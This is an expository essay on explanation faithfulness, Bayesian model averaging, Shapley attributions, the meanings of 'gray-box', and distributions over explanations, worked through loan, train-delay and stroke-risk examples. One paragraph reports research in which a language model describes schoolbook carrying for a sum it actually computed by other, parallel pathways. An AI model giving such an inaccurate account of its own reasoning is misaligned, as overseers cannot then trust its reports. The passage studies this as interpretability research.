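# Gray-box and Bayesian explanation models: when one prediction has several explanations

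## Predictions, explanations and Bayesian models: the background

A predictive model is a rule that takes a list of features describing a case, such as a loan applicant's income or a patient's blood pressure, and outputs a prediction, which may be a number, a category or a probability. In machine learning, a computer fits the rule to past cases, and the fitted rule can be too large for anyone to follow. The field of explainable AI tries to give people usable accounts of what such models do. Much of the demand comes from settings where someone is responsible for the output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, mention the clinician who needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and the US lender who must by law give a refused applicant the "principal reasons" for the refusal.

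A model's prediction can have more than one explanation, even when people can read much of the model. Such partly readable models are called "gray-box", though the term has several senses. Bayesian models are the clearest case. A Bayesian model keeps several candidate accounts of the data, assigns each a probability, and combines their predictions. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, a survey by Belle and Papantonis (2020), lists Bayesian models among the transparent kinds, for which a separate explanation after the fact is "not needed". That conclusion seems premature, because a person may understand every candidate and still not know which to cite as the reason for a prediction.

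A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all possible inputs, while a local explanation describes why it produced one output for one input, such as the answer it gave a particular applicant. Belle and Papantonis point out that a local explanation need not hold for the model as a whole. Many local methods build a small, readable model that imitates the large one near the case in question. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, named this smaller model the "explanation model".

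The most common stand-in is a sum of a base value and one number for each feature, where the total matches the model's output for the case. The feature numbers form an attribution, and each represents one feature's contribution to the prediction. A local explanation can also be a rationale, which identifies the features that mattered without assigning them numbers.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

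An explanation can convince its reader and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers often confuse the two. They worry most about explanations that are highly plausible but not very faithful. In their hypothetical example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads the accompanying explanation, and takes it to be the model's real reasoning.

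Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) provides a real example. Researchers at the company traced how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found two paths running in parallel. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, the other determines the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it got 95, the model describes the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1. That method is a correct way to add the numbers, but it does not match the computation the researchers traced. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but learned to do arithmetic without any such guide.

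Anthropic concedes that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that the tools may introduce artefacts. A carrying step could therefore exist in the untraced part. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, accordingly treat the case as one of omission and class explanations of this type as lossy rather than false. This milder verdict fits the evidence better, but the reply is still unfaithful by their definition, which requires an explanation to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they relate.

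Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging how sensible it sounds. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a person who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and would not need one. Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing the input and observing the output. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a test of this kind, based on whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. Two other tests apply to rationales. Sufficiency measures whether the chosen features alone are enough to sustain the prediction, and comprehensiveness measures whether removing them causes the prediction to fail. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. So researchers broadly agree that "faithful" means accurate about the model's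 behaviour on this input, but they have no single agreed way to measure it. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property, since any explanation simplifies and will therefore be wrong somewhere.

### Bayes' rule and the averaged prediction

*A Conceptual Introduction to Bayesian Model Averaging* (Hinne, Gronau and colleagues, 2020) begins with a traveller whose train is late. The traveller considers three possible causes and gives a probability of 0.15 to an accident, 0.25 to a hailstorm and 0.60 to a slow freight train ahead. An accident would mean hours of delay and a hailstorm about half an hour, while with a freight train ahead, the late train might arrive at any moment. Each cause is a candidate model of the situation, with its own prediction of the wait.

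The probability of a candidate before the data arrive is its prior. The likelihood is the probability that the candidate gave to the data that then arrived. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the candidate's probability once the data are in:

P(Hᵢ | data) = P(data | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) / Σⱼ P(data | Hⱼ) × P(Hⱼ)

Here Hᵢ is candidate number i. The sum below the line runs over all the candidates and makes the posteriors add up to 1.

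Suppose, with invented figures, that ten minutes go by without a train, and that this was certain to happen after an accident, 90% likely after hail and 30% likely behind a freight train. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.15 for the accident, 0.225 for the hail and 0.18 for the freight train. Dividing each by their sum, 0.555, gives posteriors of about 27%, 41% and 32%. The freight train was clearly the most probable explanation at first, but hail now is, with a probability still below 50%.

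For a prediction, the traveller does not have to choose among the causes. The posterior predictive averages what the candidates predict, with the posteriors as weights:

P(y | data) = Σᵢ P(y | Hᵢ, data) × P(Hᵢ | data)

where y is the quantity to predict. If the remaining wait is three hours after an accident, thirty minutes after hail and five minutes behind a freight train, the average wait comes to about 62 minutes. None of the three causes leads to a wait of 62 minutes. Hinne and colleagues warn about exactly this. When the candidates disagree sharply, a single averaged figure can be one that no candidate supports, although it remains the best single guess if the aim is to keep the squared error small.

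Statisticians have good reasons to average anyway. In *Bayesian model averaging*, the standard tutorial, Hoeting, Madigan and colleagues object that selecting one model and then proceeding as if it had generated the data produces over-confident conclusions. If the traveller had settled on the freight train at the outset, the traveller would have had a 40% chance of being wrong. One weakness of averaging is that someone must choose the priors. The common choice is to give every candidate the same prior, and Hinne and colleagues advise trying others to see whether the conclusions hold.

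They also call the candidates a "nuisance factor" when prediction is the goal. The traveller deciding whether to take a taxi needs the wait and can ignore its cause. The average doesn't help a traveller who wants to know why the train is late, because it has removed the cause.

### Three lending rules

A small loan example illustrates the difficulty. A bank records whether each applicant has a steady job (feature A) and savings (feature B). Each feature is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 if not, so (1,0) means a steady job without savings. The bank considers three rules for who will repay: "if A", "if B", and "if A and B". A rule predicts repayment when its condition holds and default when it does not. Under each rule, the prediction is wrong 10% of the time. The bank approves an applicant when the prediction is repayment.

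In the bank's past records, A and B nearly always agree, because borrowers with steady jobs tended to have savings and borrowers without jobs tended to have none. When the two features agree, all three rules make the same prediction, so the bank cannot use these records to tell the rules apart, however many it collects. The features differ in only two records, one (1,0) and one (0,1), and both borrowers repaid.

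Suppose a new applicant has a job and savings. All three rules approve her. The first does so because of her job alone, the second because of her savings alone, and the third, "if A and B", because she has both. An attribution can express these reasons as numbers.

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint cost among the players who ran it up. Applied to a prediction, it treats the features as the players and the output as the sum to divide. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe the procedure as follows. Put the features in a random order, add them one at a time, and note how much the output changes when each one enters. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. In symbols, with N the set of all features and v(S) the output when only the features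 in the set S are present, feature i receives

Σ [ |S|! (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves i out.

A model needs some value for every feature, so "absent" requires a definition. Baseline Shapley, the version that Sundararajan and Najmi recommend, gives an absent feature its value in a fixed reference case, the baseline. For the loan the natural baseline is (0,0), an applicant with neither job nor savings. With two features there are only two orders, each with weight one half. Write f for a rule's verdict, 1 for repayment and 0 for default. For the applicant with both features,

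A's value = ½ [f(1,0) − f(0,0)] + ½ [f(1,1) − f(0,1)]

The first bracket is the effect of adding the job when the applicant has nothing, and the second is the effect of adding it when the applicant already has savings. B's value is calculated the same way, with the roles swapped.

| Rule | f(1,1) | f(1,0) | f(0,1) | f(0,0) | A's value | B's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| if A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
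| if B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| if A and B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

In every row the two values add up to f(1,1) − f(0,0), which is 1. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property efficiency. A feature that a rule never uses gets zero (the dummy property), and two features that are interchangeable in a rule get equal shares (symmetry), as they do under "if A and B".

Properties like these account for much of the method's popularity. Lundberg and Lee argued that only one additive attribution satisfies three such requirements, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) has since proved uniqueness under a slightly different list of four. The attribution is unique only once someone has decided how to treat an absent feature. Lundberg and Lee infer its likely values from the features that are present. In the bank's records, savings strongly predict having a job, so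 their version would credit savings even under the rule "if A", which ignores them. The baseline version gives savings zero under that rule, which better answers the question of what the rule used. A US bank has proposed using Baseline Shapley contributions to select the reasons in its refusal notices, a procedure that Shanklin and colleagues examine in detail.

The "if A and B" rule also shows why the checks on rationales can disagree. The rationale "because she has a steady job" gets the best possible score for comprehensiveness, because removing the job turns the approval into a refusal. It gets the worst possible score for sufficiency, because keeping the job but removing the savings also produces a refusal.

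The rules in the table can lead to different decisions for other applicants, and for this one if her circumstances change. If she spent all her savings, the bank would still approve her under "if A" but would turn her down under either of the other rules.

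## What makes a model gray-box

The bank can read each of its three lending rules in full, yet it still has three different reasons for approving the same applicant. Many engineers would be surprised to see such a model called "gray-box", because they use the term to describe where a model's content comes from. *An Engineer-Friendly Terminology of White, Black and Grey-Box Models* (Boos, Mälzer and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the term is widely used but has no clear definition. It has at least four meanings in current use.

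### Four uses of the word

System identification is the branch of engineering that builds mathematical models of physical processes from measurements. In this field, the colour of the box refers to where the model's knowledge comes from. According to a project description from DTU, the Technical University of Denmark, a black-box model uses only measurements, a white-box model uses only prior knowledge, and grey-box methods combine the two. Bohlin's *Practical Grey-box Process Identification* (2006) also combines prior knowledge with experimental data.

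Take a heated room that cools overnight. By Newton's law of cooling, its temperature T falls in proportion to the gap between T and the outdoor temperature:

dT/dt = −k (T − T_outdoor)

The equation comes from theory, and the engineer estimates k, which depends on the walls and windows, from thermometer readings. The DTU methods use Bayesian statistics for this estimate, typically with stochastic differential equations, which add a random term for disturbances. *Grey Box Modelling* (Sohlberg and Jacobsen, 2008) divides the field into five branches according to how the modeller handles prior knowledge. Most working models combine theory and data, so in this sense most are gray to some degree, whether or not anyone can read them.

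Machine learning researchers more often use "gray-box" to mean a model that combines readable and opaque parts. In Pintelas, Livieris and Pintelas (2020), *A Grey-Box Ensemble Model Exploiting Black-Box Accuracy and White-Box Intrinsic Interpretability*, a black box trains on a small set of labelled cases, predicts labels for a larger unlabelled pool, and adds its most confident predictions to the training set. After several rounds, a white box trains on the enlarged set and makes all the final predictions. On six datasets from education, finance and medicine, Pintelas and colleagues report accuracy comparable to a black box and considerably better than a white box alone.

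*Greybox XAI* (Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues, 2022) uses an opaque model for part of the prediction itself. A neural network marks the parts of an object in an image. A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability, then names the object from the list of parts. This produces explanations such as "It is a rabbit because it has droopy ears, a muzzle and fur." In a third arrangement, Vernon, Masuyama and Nojima (2024) send easy inputs to a readable classifier and difficult ones to a more powerful opaque one.

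Each of these hybrids leaves something different unexplained. A reader can follow every prediction made by the model of Pintelas and colleagues, but cannot tell where many of its training labels came from. The explanations in *Greybox XAI* don't cover how the detector works, and Bennetot and colleagues acknowledge that the framework cannot explain why the network found droopy ears. The scheme of Vernon and colleagues gives no readable explanation for the difficult cases, which may be the ones where people most want one.

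"Gray-box" can also describe a model that falls in the middle of a scale of readability. Aldeia and de França (2024) use it this way in *Interpretability in Symbolic Regression*. In symbolic regression, an algorithm searches for a mathematical formula that fits the data. Anyone can look at the formula, but a long one may be hard to understand. They admit that the classification is sometimes subjective, and that a linear model with enough features can become gray-box or black-box.

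In software testing, "gray-box" describes how much the tester knows about a system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary lists gray-box testing under *focused testing*, which it defines as testing that assumes some knowledge of the internal structure. AI auditors make a similar distinction. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) contrasts black-box access, where auditors can only query a system and observe its outputs, with white-box access to internals such as its weights. A neural network with published weights is a white box in this sense, even if nobody who downloads it can follow what it does.

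Boos and colleagues describe how engineers used to classify models as white-box or black-box by the source of their knowledge, then shifted to classifying them by explainability as machine learning spread. The two criteria can conflict. Linear regression is traditionally a black box, because engineers fit it to data without physical theory, but Pintelas and colleagues list it as a white box because people can read it. Boos and colleagues therefore propose a map with two axes, one for complexity and one for the balance between theory and data. On this map, Hooke's law, which relates the force on a spring to its stretch, is white because it is simple and theoretical, while a deep neural network is black because it is complex and data-driven. They label finite-element simulations, which are theoretical but complex, "human-grey", and decision trees, which are data-driven but simple, "data-grey".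 The map separates cases that the old terms conflate, but its theory axis is also supposed to measure interpretability, which is hard to reconcile with placing readable decision trees at the data end.

### Lipton's three levels of transparency

We also need to define "readable." *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates three levels at which a person might understand a model. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. Algorithmic transparency is about understanding the training procedure, for example having a proof that training will reach a unique solution. No type of model is automatically transparent. Lipton argues that an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent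 than a compact neural network.

Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, keep Lipton's names for the three levels of transparency but redefine the last, algorithmic transparency, as a user's ability to understand how the model gets from an input to an output. They also nest the levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions do not guarantee this, because a person can work through a list of three rules even if nobody understands the search that produced it. His version is more useful for Bayesian models, where it matters whether the data determine a single answer. Lipton says little about Bayesian methods, but his levels extend to them easily enough.

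A Bayesian linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of the features, and keeps a posterior over the weights instead of one fixed set. With few features it is simulatable, since the average prediction is the same sum with the average weights put in:

E[y | x, data] = Σᵢ xᵢ × E[wᵢ | data]

where xᵢ is the value of feature i and wᵢ its weight. Each weight also has a meaning, the strength of the association between a feature and the outcome. Lipton warns that such meanings are fragile. The association between vaccination and flu risk, for instance, can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy. As for training, if the prior and the noise are both normal distributions and the size of the noise is known, a formula gives the posterior exactly, and there is only one. That unique solution is a distribution, however, and it contains many sets of weights.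 If job and savings always agreed in the bank's records, the data would tell the bank about the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it between them.

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables in which arrows represent direct dependencies, for example from diseases to symptoms. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. The network's strength is decomposability, because a doctor can check the probability of fever given flu without looking at the rest. A person can simulate only small networks by hand. With twenty diseases that may each be present or absent, applying Bayes' rule directly means summing over 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million. Faster algorithms exist, but they are harder to follow.

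Algorithmic transparency here depends on whether experts or a computer made the graph. If experts drew it and filled in the tables, the observed symptoms determine one posterior over the diseases. If a computer learned the graph from data, the data may not determine the direction of the arrows. For two variables, P(A) × P(B | A) = P(B) × P(A | B), so an arrow from A to B can fit any set of records exactly as well as an arrow from B to A.

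A Bayesian rule list checks if–then rules in order and uses the first one whose condition holds to make the prediction. The model keeps a posterior over the possible lists. Any one short list is easy to simulate and decompose, but the whole collection is not. With 100 candidate conditions, there are 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 ordered lists of three, even without counting the different predictions each rule could make. A computer therefore usually samples lists from the posterior, and it can be hard to tell whether it has sampled for long enough. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues rate rule learners as transparent, but note that more rules and longer conditions make them less so.

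A Bayesian neural network, which has a posterior over its weights, does badly at every level. A person cannot simulate even one typical network drawn from the posterior, and a single weight rarely means anything by itself. The exact posterior is also too hard to compute, so developers have to approximate it.

### The disagreement over Bayesian models

Published classifications of Bayesian models appear to contradict each other. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues count them as transparent and mark explanation after the fact as "Not needed". Belle and Papantonis reach the same verdict, and Pintelas and colleagues list Bayesian networks as white boxes. Bennetot and colleagues also call Bayesian models transparent, but four of those five researchers worked on the Barredo Arrieta survey, so this is hardly independent support.

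Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, is more optimistic about Bayesian networks. His proposed "Glassbox Framework" places one between a language model and a decision, such as whether someone is eligible for a benefit. Experts specify the network in advance. The language model reads the case and suggests values for the variables, the network checks them for consistency and calculates the probabilities, and a language model then puts the result into words. Leonelli argues that people can inspect the structure that produces the output. He uses "glass box" for the whole architecture, which would be a grey box by the definition of Pintelas and colleagues because it joins a readable network to opaque language models. Leonelli concedes that the translation between the language models and the network is the most uncertain part, and the framework is so far a concept with a worked scenario.

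By contrast, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) say in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* that Bayesian neural networks have only "a limited form of transparency", which comes from the prior over the weights. For individual predictions, they consider these networks as much a black box as ordinary ones.

Most of this conflict arises because the two groups are classifying different things. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe a Bayesian model as usually a graph of variables, such as diseases and symptoms. Bykov and colleagues are discussing networks whose weights have no names. A model is Bayesian because of how it handles uncertainty, whether or not people can read the candidates.

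Decision trees are another example. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call small trees simulatable, but hold that a combination of trees loses every transparent property. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) likewise treats Bayesian ensembles of decision trees as black boxes, and describes a method that interprets such an ensemble through a single "confident" tree. The black-box label is fair for an ensemble of thousands of trees, but it seems too harsh for an ensemble of three small ones, which a patient reader could work through one by one.

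It is still disputed whether a readable structure makes further explanation unnecessary. Leonelli's strongest argument is that a person affected by a decision can point to a particular variable or dependency in the network and challenge it, which is a real advantage over an explanation from a separate model. But suppose a medical network gives two diseases equal probability after a patient develops a fever. The doctor can see from its tables exactly how the figures arose and still not know which disease to name as the cause. It is reasonable to say that further explanation is "not needed" to understand how the network calculated its answer, but much less reasonable to say so about why this patient has a fever.

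### Opacity and plurality

From here on, "gray-box" refers to a model whose structure people can inspect, but which yields several explanations of a prediction without selecting one. This is not a standard definition. The engineers at DTU use the term differently. This definition also differs from the hybrid sense, because a model can meet it without having any opaque part.

A good objection to the term "gray-box" is that it may confuse two separate dimensions, opacity and plurality. Opacity is how hard it is for people to follow how a model reaches its output. Plurality is how many explanations the model gives for that output, where an explanation means the input features that the prediction depends on. The table tests this objection by listing any example found for each combination of the two.

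| | One explanation | Several explanations, none selected |
|---|---|---|
| Readable structure | The rule "if A": the bank approves the applicant because of her job | The three lending rules, each with a probability: her job, her savings, or both |
| Opaque structure | A neural network that gives the same verdict as "if A" for every applicant: her job | A Bayesian neural network: networks drawn from the posterior rely on different parts of the same image |

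An opaque network can have just one explanation. Two yes-or-no features allow only four kinds of applicant, so the bank can try all four and find that savings never change the verdict, without understanding any of the network's weights. Among readable models, a set of equally accurate decision trees that use different features belongs in the same cell as the lending rules, provided the developer keeps them all.

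The objection is correct, since every cell has an example. Plurality and opacity are separate problems, so "gray" is misleading if it suggests a shade between white and black. They also need different remedies. Better access, or better tools for reading networks, would help with an opaque model. The bank already has complete access to its three rules, and inspecting them further will not show which one to cite, but more records of borrowers with only a job or only savings might help. "Gray" still describes the position of someone who asks for a reason, because they learn more from the three rules than from a black box but less than from a single rule.

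A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would reverse the model's output. Pintelas and colleagues call it a big disadvantage that one case may have several such explanations, since this would confuse most people. They may be right about the confusion, but it does not follow that any of the explanations is wrong, or that a method that returned only one would describe the model better.

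A posterior does not always produce several explanations. The candidate models of the cooling room differ only in k, and in all of them the temperature falls because heat escapes outdoors, so the engineer has one explanation with an uncertain number in it. The lending rules do give several explanations, because they differ in which features matter.

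## How a posterior over models becomes a distribution over explanations

The bank keeps all three lending rules, so it can explain an approval under each rule in turn and attach the rule's probability to the result. The same procedure works for any Bayesian model. Draw one candidate at random, with chances set by the posterior. Explain its prediction for the case as if no other candidate existed, then repeat with a fresh draw. After many draws, the share that produced a particular explanation estimates that explanation's probability. With only a few candidates, one can skip the drawing and add up the posteriors:

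P(e | x, data) = Σ P(m | data), over all models m for which E(m, x) = e

For a case x, E(m, x) is the explanation of model m's output. The explanation distribution gives each explanation the total posterior probability of the models that yield it. Mathematicians call this distribution a pushforward because E carries probability from models to explanations.

A neural network's weights vary continuously, so the sum becomes an integral. For any set S of attributions, such as all those that give the top value to one region of an image,

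P(R ∈ S | x, data) = ∫ 1[R_W(x) ∈ S] p(W | data) dW

where W stands for the weights, R_W(x) is the attribution under those weights, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. Bykov and colleagues describe this procedure for Bayesian neural networks, but they print a different formula:

p(R | x, data) = ∫ R_W(x) p(W | data) dW

Read literally, the right-hand side is the average attribution, a single set of numbers rather than a distribution. Bykov and colleagues kept the formula in their 2025 published version, although their text and experiments clearly concern the whole distribution. The difference matters because hardly any model may give an attribution close to the average, as the loan example shows.

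### The loan example in numbers

Suppose the bank gives each rule a prior of one third. All three rules make the same prediction for borrowers who have both a job and savings, or neither, so those records multiply every rule's likelihood by the same factor, which cancels in Bayes' rule. The other two borrowers, one with only a job and one with only savings, both repaid. The rule "if A" predicts repayment for the borrower with only a job and default for the borrower with only savings. It therefore gives their repayments probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. "If B" makes the opposite predictions, so its likelihood is also 0.09. "If A and B" predicts default for both, so its likelihood is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Dividing each likelihood by their total, 0.19, gives the posteriors.

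| Rule | Likelihood | Posterior | Values of job and savings for applicant (1,1) | Posterior if one more (1,0) borrower repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| if A | 0.09 | 47.4% | 1 and 0 | 89.0% |
| if B | 0.09 | 47.4% | 0 and 1 | 9.9% |
| if A and B | 0.01 | 5.3% | ½ and ½ | 1.1% |

All three rules approve the applicant with both features and predict a 90% chance that she repays, so the posterior predictive is also 90%. Their explanations differ, and the top two tie at 47.4% each. The average attribution is 0.474 × 1 + 0.053 × ½ = 0.5 for her job and the same for her savings. This matches the explanation under "if A and B", the least probable rule. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the two features shared the credit, which is false under the two other rules, which together hold 94.7% of the posterior.

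An applicant with a job but no savings has a predicted chance of repayment of 0.474 × 0.9 + 0.474 × 0.1 + 0.053 × 0.1, or about 0.48, so the bank would narrowly refuse her. Two of the three models, "if B" and "if A and B", predict default because she has no savings. The probability that "no savings" is the explanation is therefore the sum of their posteriors, 10/19, or 52.6%.

Uncertainty about a prediction therefore differs from uncertainty about its explanation, though the two often rise together. *Visualizing the Diversity of Representations Learned by Bayesian Neural Networks* (Grinwald, Bykov and colleagues, 2022) compared the visual features that different networks from the same posterior had learned. The more diverse these features were, the more uncertain the combined output tended to be. But as the applicant with both features shows, a prediction can be confident even when its explanation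 is uncertain.

More borrowers with both features, or with neither, would not break the tie. One more borrower who has only a job and repays would raise the probability of "if A" to 89.0%. However, the bank refuses such applicants because their predicted chance of repaying is 48%, so it never finds out whether they would have repaid.

### Bayesian rule lists

Realistic model classes have far more than three candidates. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, developed Bayesian rule lists for medical prediction. The first condition in the list that applies to a case determines the prediction and serves as the reason for it. Their small example for Titanic passengers gives adult men a 21% chance of survival, then third-class passengers 44%, first-class passengers 96% and everyone else 88%. A girl in third class gets 44% because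 the third-class condition is the first that applies to her. They note that this is possibly one of many such lists.

Before any fitting starts, an algorithm collects candidate conditions that apply to enough people, such as "diabetes and heart disease". The prior describes a way to make up a list from them at random. It draws the number of rules, then the number of conditions that each rule combines, and finally picks each rule at random from the unused candidates of that size:

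P(list) = P(m | λ) × Πⱼ P(cⱼ | η) × P(rule j | cⱼ)

where m is the number of rules and cⱼ the number of conditions in rule j. Both come from Poisson distributions, which are standard distributions for counts, cut off so that the list cannot use more candidates than exist. The settings λ and η are roughly the expected length of the list and the expected size of a rule. For the stroke study, Letham and colleagues set them to 3 and 1 so that the lists would be about as complex as the scores that doctors already use. The prior therefore reflects a wish for readable lists as well as beliefs about stroke, and the explanation probabilities inherit both.

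The likelihood is higher for lists that better separate patients who had a stroke from those who didn't. A rule that catches n patients, s of whom had a stroke, predicts a stroke risk of (s + 1)/(n + 2). The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm samples the lists. It starts from a random list and repeatedly proposes to move, add or remove a rule. It accepts each proposal with a probability chosen so that, in the long run, lists appear in proportion to their posterior probability. Letham and colleagues ran the algorithm three times from different starting lists, discarded the first half of each run, and checked that the runs agreed.

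The study used insurance records of 12,586 patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Within a year of the diagnosis, 14% had a stroke. The features were 4,146 drugs and medical conditions, plus age and sex. One of the resulting lists begins with paralysis of one side of the body in patients over 60 (a 58.9% risk of stroke), followed by cerebrovascular disorder (47.8%) and transient ischaemic attack, or "mini-stroke" (23.8%), and ends with age alone.

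Under this list, a 75-year-old woman with both one-sided paralysis and an earlier mini-stroke gets her predicted risk because of the paralysis. If the sampler moves the mini-stroke rule to the top, the mini-stroke becomes the reason instead. The probability that paralysis is the reason is the share of sampled lists in which the paralysis rule is the first to apply to her. Letham and colleagues did not calculate such shares, but their sampler already produces the lists needed to do so.

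To choose the single list they display, Letham and colleagues calculate the average length of the sampled lists and the average number of conditions per rule. They keep only lists close to both averages and display the most probable of those. Without this restriction, the list with the highest posterior probability tends to be too short. With 100 single-condition candidates, there are 98 times as many ordered lists of three rules as of two. When λ is 3, the two lengths have almost equal total prior probability, so any particular list of three has 1/98 of the prior probability of any particular list of two.

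The displayed list predicts nearly as well as the full posterior. The usual measure is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had a stroke above a random patient who did not. It was 0.756 for the single list and 0.775 for the full posterior. Random forests, which combine hundreds of decision trees, scored 0.774, and CHADS₂, an established clinical score, scored 0.721. Letham and colleagues say that a classifier using the entire posterior is "no longer interpretable", and suggest showing the user several lists as example explanations. Adding each reason's share would improve on this, because users can't tell from a few examples which reasons are common.

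It is less clear how much the lists disagree. The researchers fitted the model five times, each time leaving out a different fifth of the patients, and the displayed lists had many conditions in common. That is encouraging, but any two of the training sets share three quarters of their patients. The researchers also warn that readable models are generally not unique, and recommend the full posterior to anyone who needs stability. In their simulations, which used data generated from a known list, the posterior concentrated more on that list as the number of cases rose from 100 to 5,000. Each simulated condition held or failed independently, like a coin toss, so the candidate lists often disagreed. In the bank's records, by contrast, the conditions are strongly dependent on one another.

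### BayesNAM and disagreement as information

Disagreement between explanations can itself be useful. Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), in *BayesNAM*, studied neural additive models, which use a small neural network to turn each feature into a contribution and then add the contributions up:

y = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d) + β

Plotting each fᵢ as a curve shows what its feature contributes. Kim and colleagues trained two such models on the same artificial data, changing only the random numbers used to start training. When only one of the three features was informative, the two models produced similar curves. When all three were informative, both models were more than 99.99% accurate, but one relied mainly on the second feature and the other on the third. Kim and colleagues consider neither explanation wrong, since either feature is enough for accurate predictions.

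BayesNAM replaces fixed weights with a distribution over weights, so one trained model can supply many sets of curves. The plain Bayesian version still relied on a single feature, much as one ordinary model would. Kim and colleagues made the explanations more varied by adding feature dropout, which ignores randomly chosen features during training. They also proved, for a simplified classifier, that feature dropout increases the advantage of using several features over using one. This explains why the model relies on several features, but it also means that the spread across features depends on a training setting. The percentages BayesNAM produces are therefore not strictly posterior probabilities.

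The spread was still informative on real data. In COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants that records whether they reoffended, the curves for the number of lesser juvenile offences fanned out from four offences upwards, where there were few defendants. A single model could have shown this feature as strongly raising or strongly lowering the predicted risk. For house prices in California, the curves for longitude diverged between 120° and 119° west. Kim and colleagues suspected that the effect of longitude depended on latitude, since that strip contains both expensive Santa Barbara and much cheaper Fresno. After they added a term that combines the two coordinates, the curves were closer together and the typical prediction error fell from 0.556 to 0.506.

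The remedy is more data in the first case and a different model in the second, but a developer cannot tell from the width of the spread alone which case applies. *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (2023) automates part of changing the model with a Bayesian method that selects which features to combine.

### Uncertainty about the explanation of one model

Some methods put error bars on an explanation of a single model. LIME explains a prediction by making altered copies of the case, recording the model's output for each, and fitting a weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to copies close to the original. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values in a similar way. Both can give different answers on different runs because the copies are random. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) developed Bayesian versions, BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*.

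They treat the model's output for a copy z as

y = φᵀz + ε

where φ holds the feature values that make up the attribution, and ε is the error left over. A prior on φ and the recorded outputs together give a posterior for φ. If the settings match, its average is the ordinary LIME or KernelSHAP answer, and its width shows how far to trust that answer. For one COMPAS defendant, the ranges for different features overlapped after 100 copies, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. After 2,000 copies the ranges had narrowed enough to settle the matter.

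Slack and colleagues prove that the uncertainty about φ falls to zero as the number of copies grows. Their formula for the number required implies that halving the width of the credible interval takes about four times as many queries. The error term instead converges to the mismatch between the weighted sum and the model it approximates, so a very precise attribution can still describe the model poorly.

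This posterior describes one model that is already fixed, whereas the bank's posterior is about which model to believe. A developer who estimates attributions for many sampled models faces both kinds of uncertainty at once. If the estimates are right on average, the total variance of a feature's value splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between models + average variance of the estimate within a model

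Further queries reduce only the second part. In the loan example, the bank can make that part zero by trying all four kinds of applicant on each rule. The value of the job is still 1, 0 or ½ depending on the rule, with a standard deviation of about 0.49. Only new evidence about borrowers or different priors will change that spread.

### What approximate posteriors leave out

The approximations that developers use for a large neural network's posterior affect which explanations appear, and how often.

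A posterior over weights also looks more varied than it is, because many weight settings compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged. With suitable activation functions, so does flipping the sign of a unit's weights, as long as the next layer compensates. In *Split personalities in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yallup, Handley and colleagues (2022) count at least 2ᴺ × N! equivalent settings for a layer with N units, which is about 3.7 billion for ten units. A Shapley value depends only on the function the network computes, so these settings all yield the same explanation, and their posterior probabilities all count toward it.

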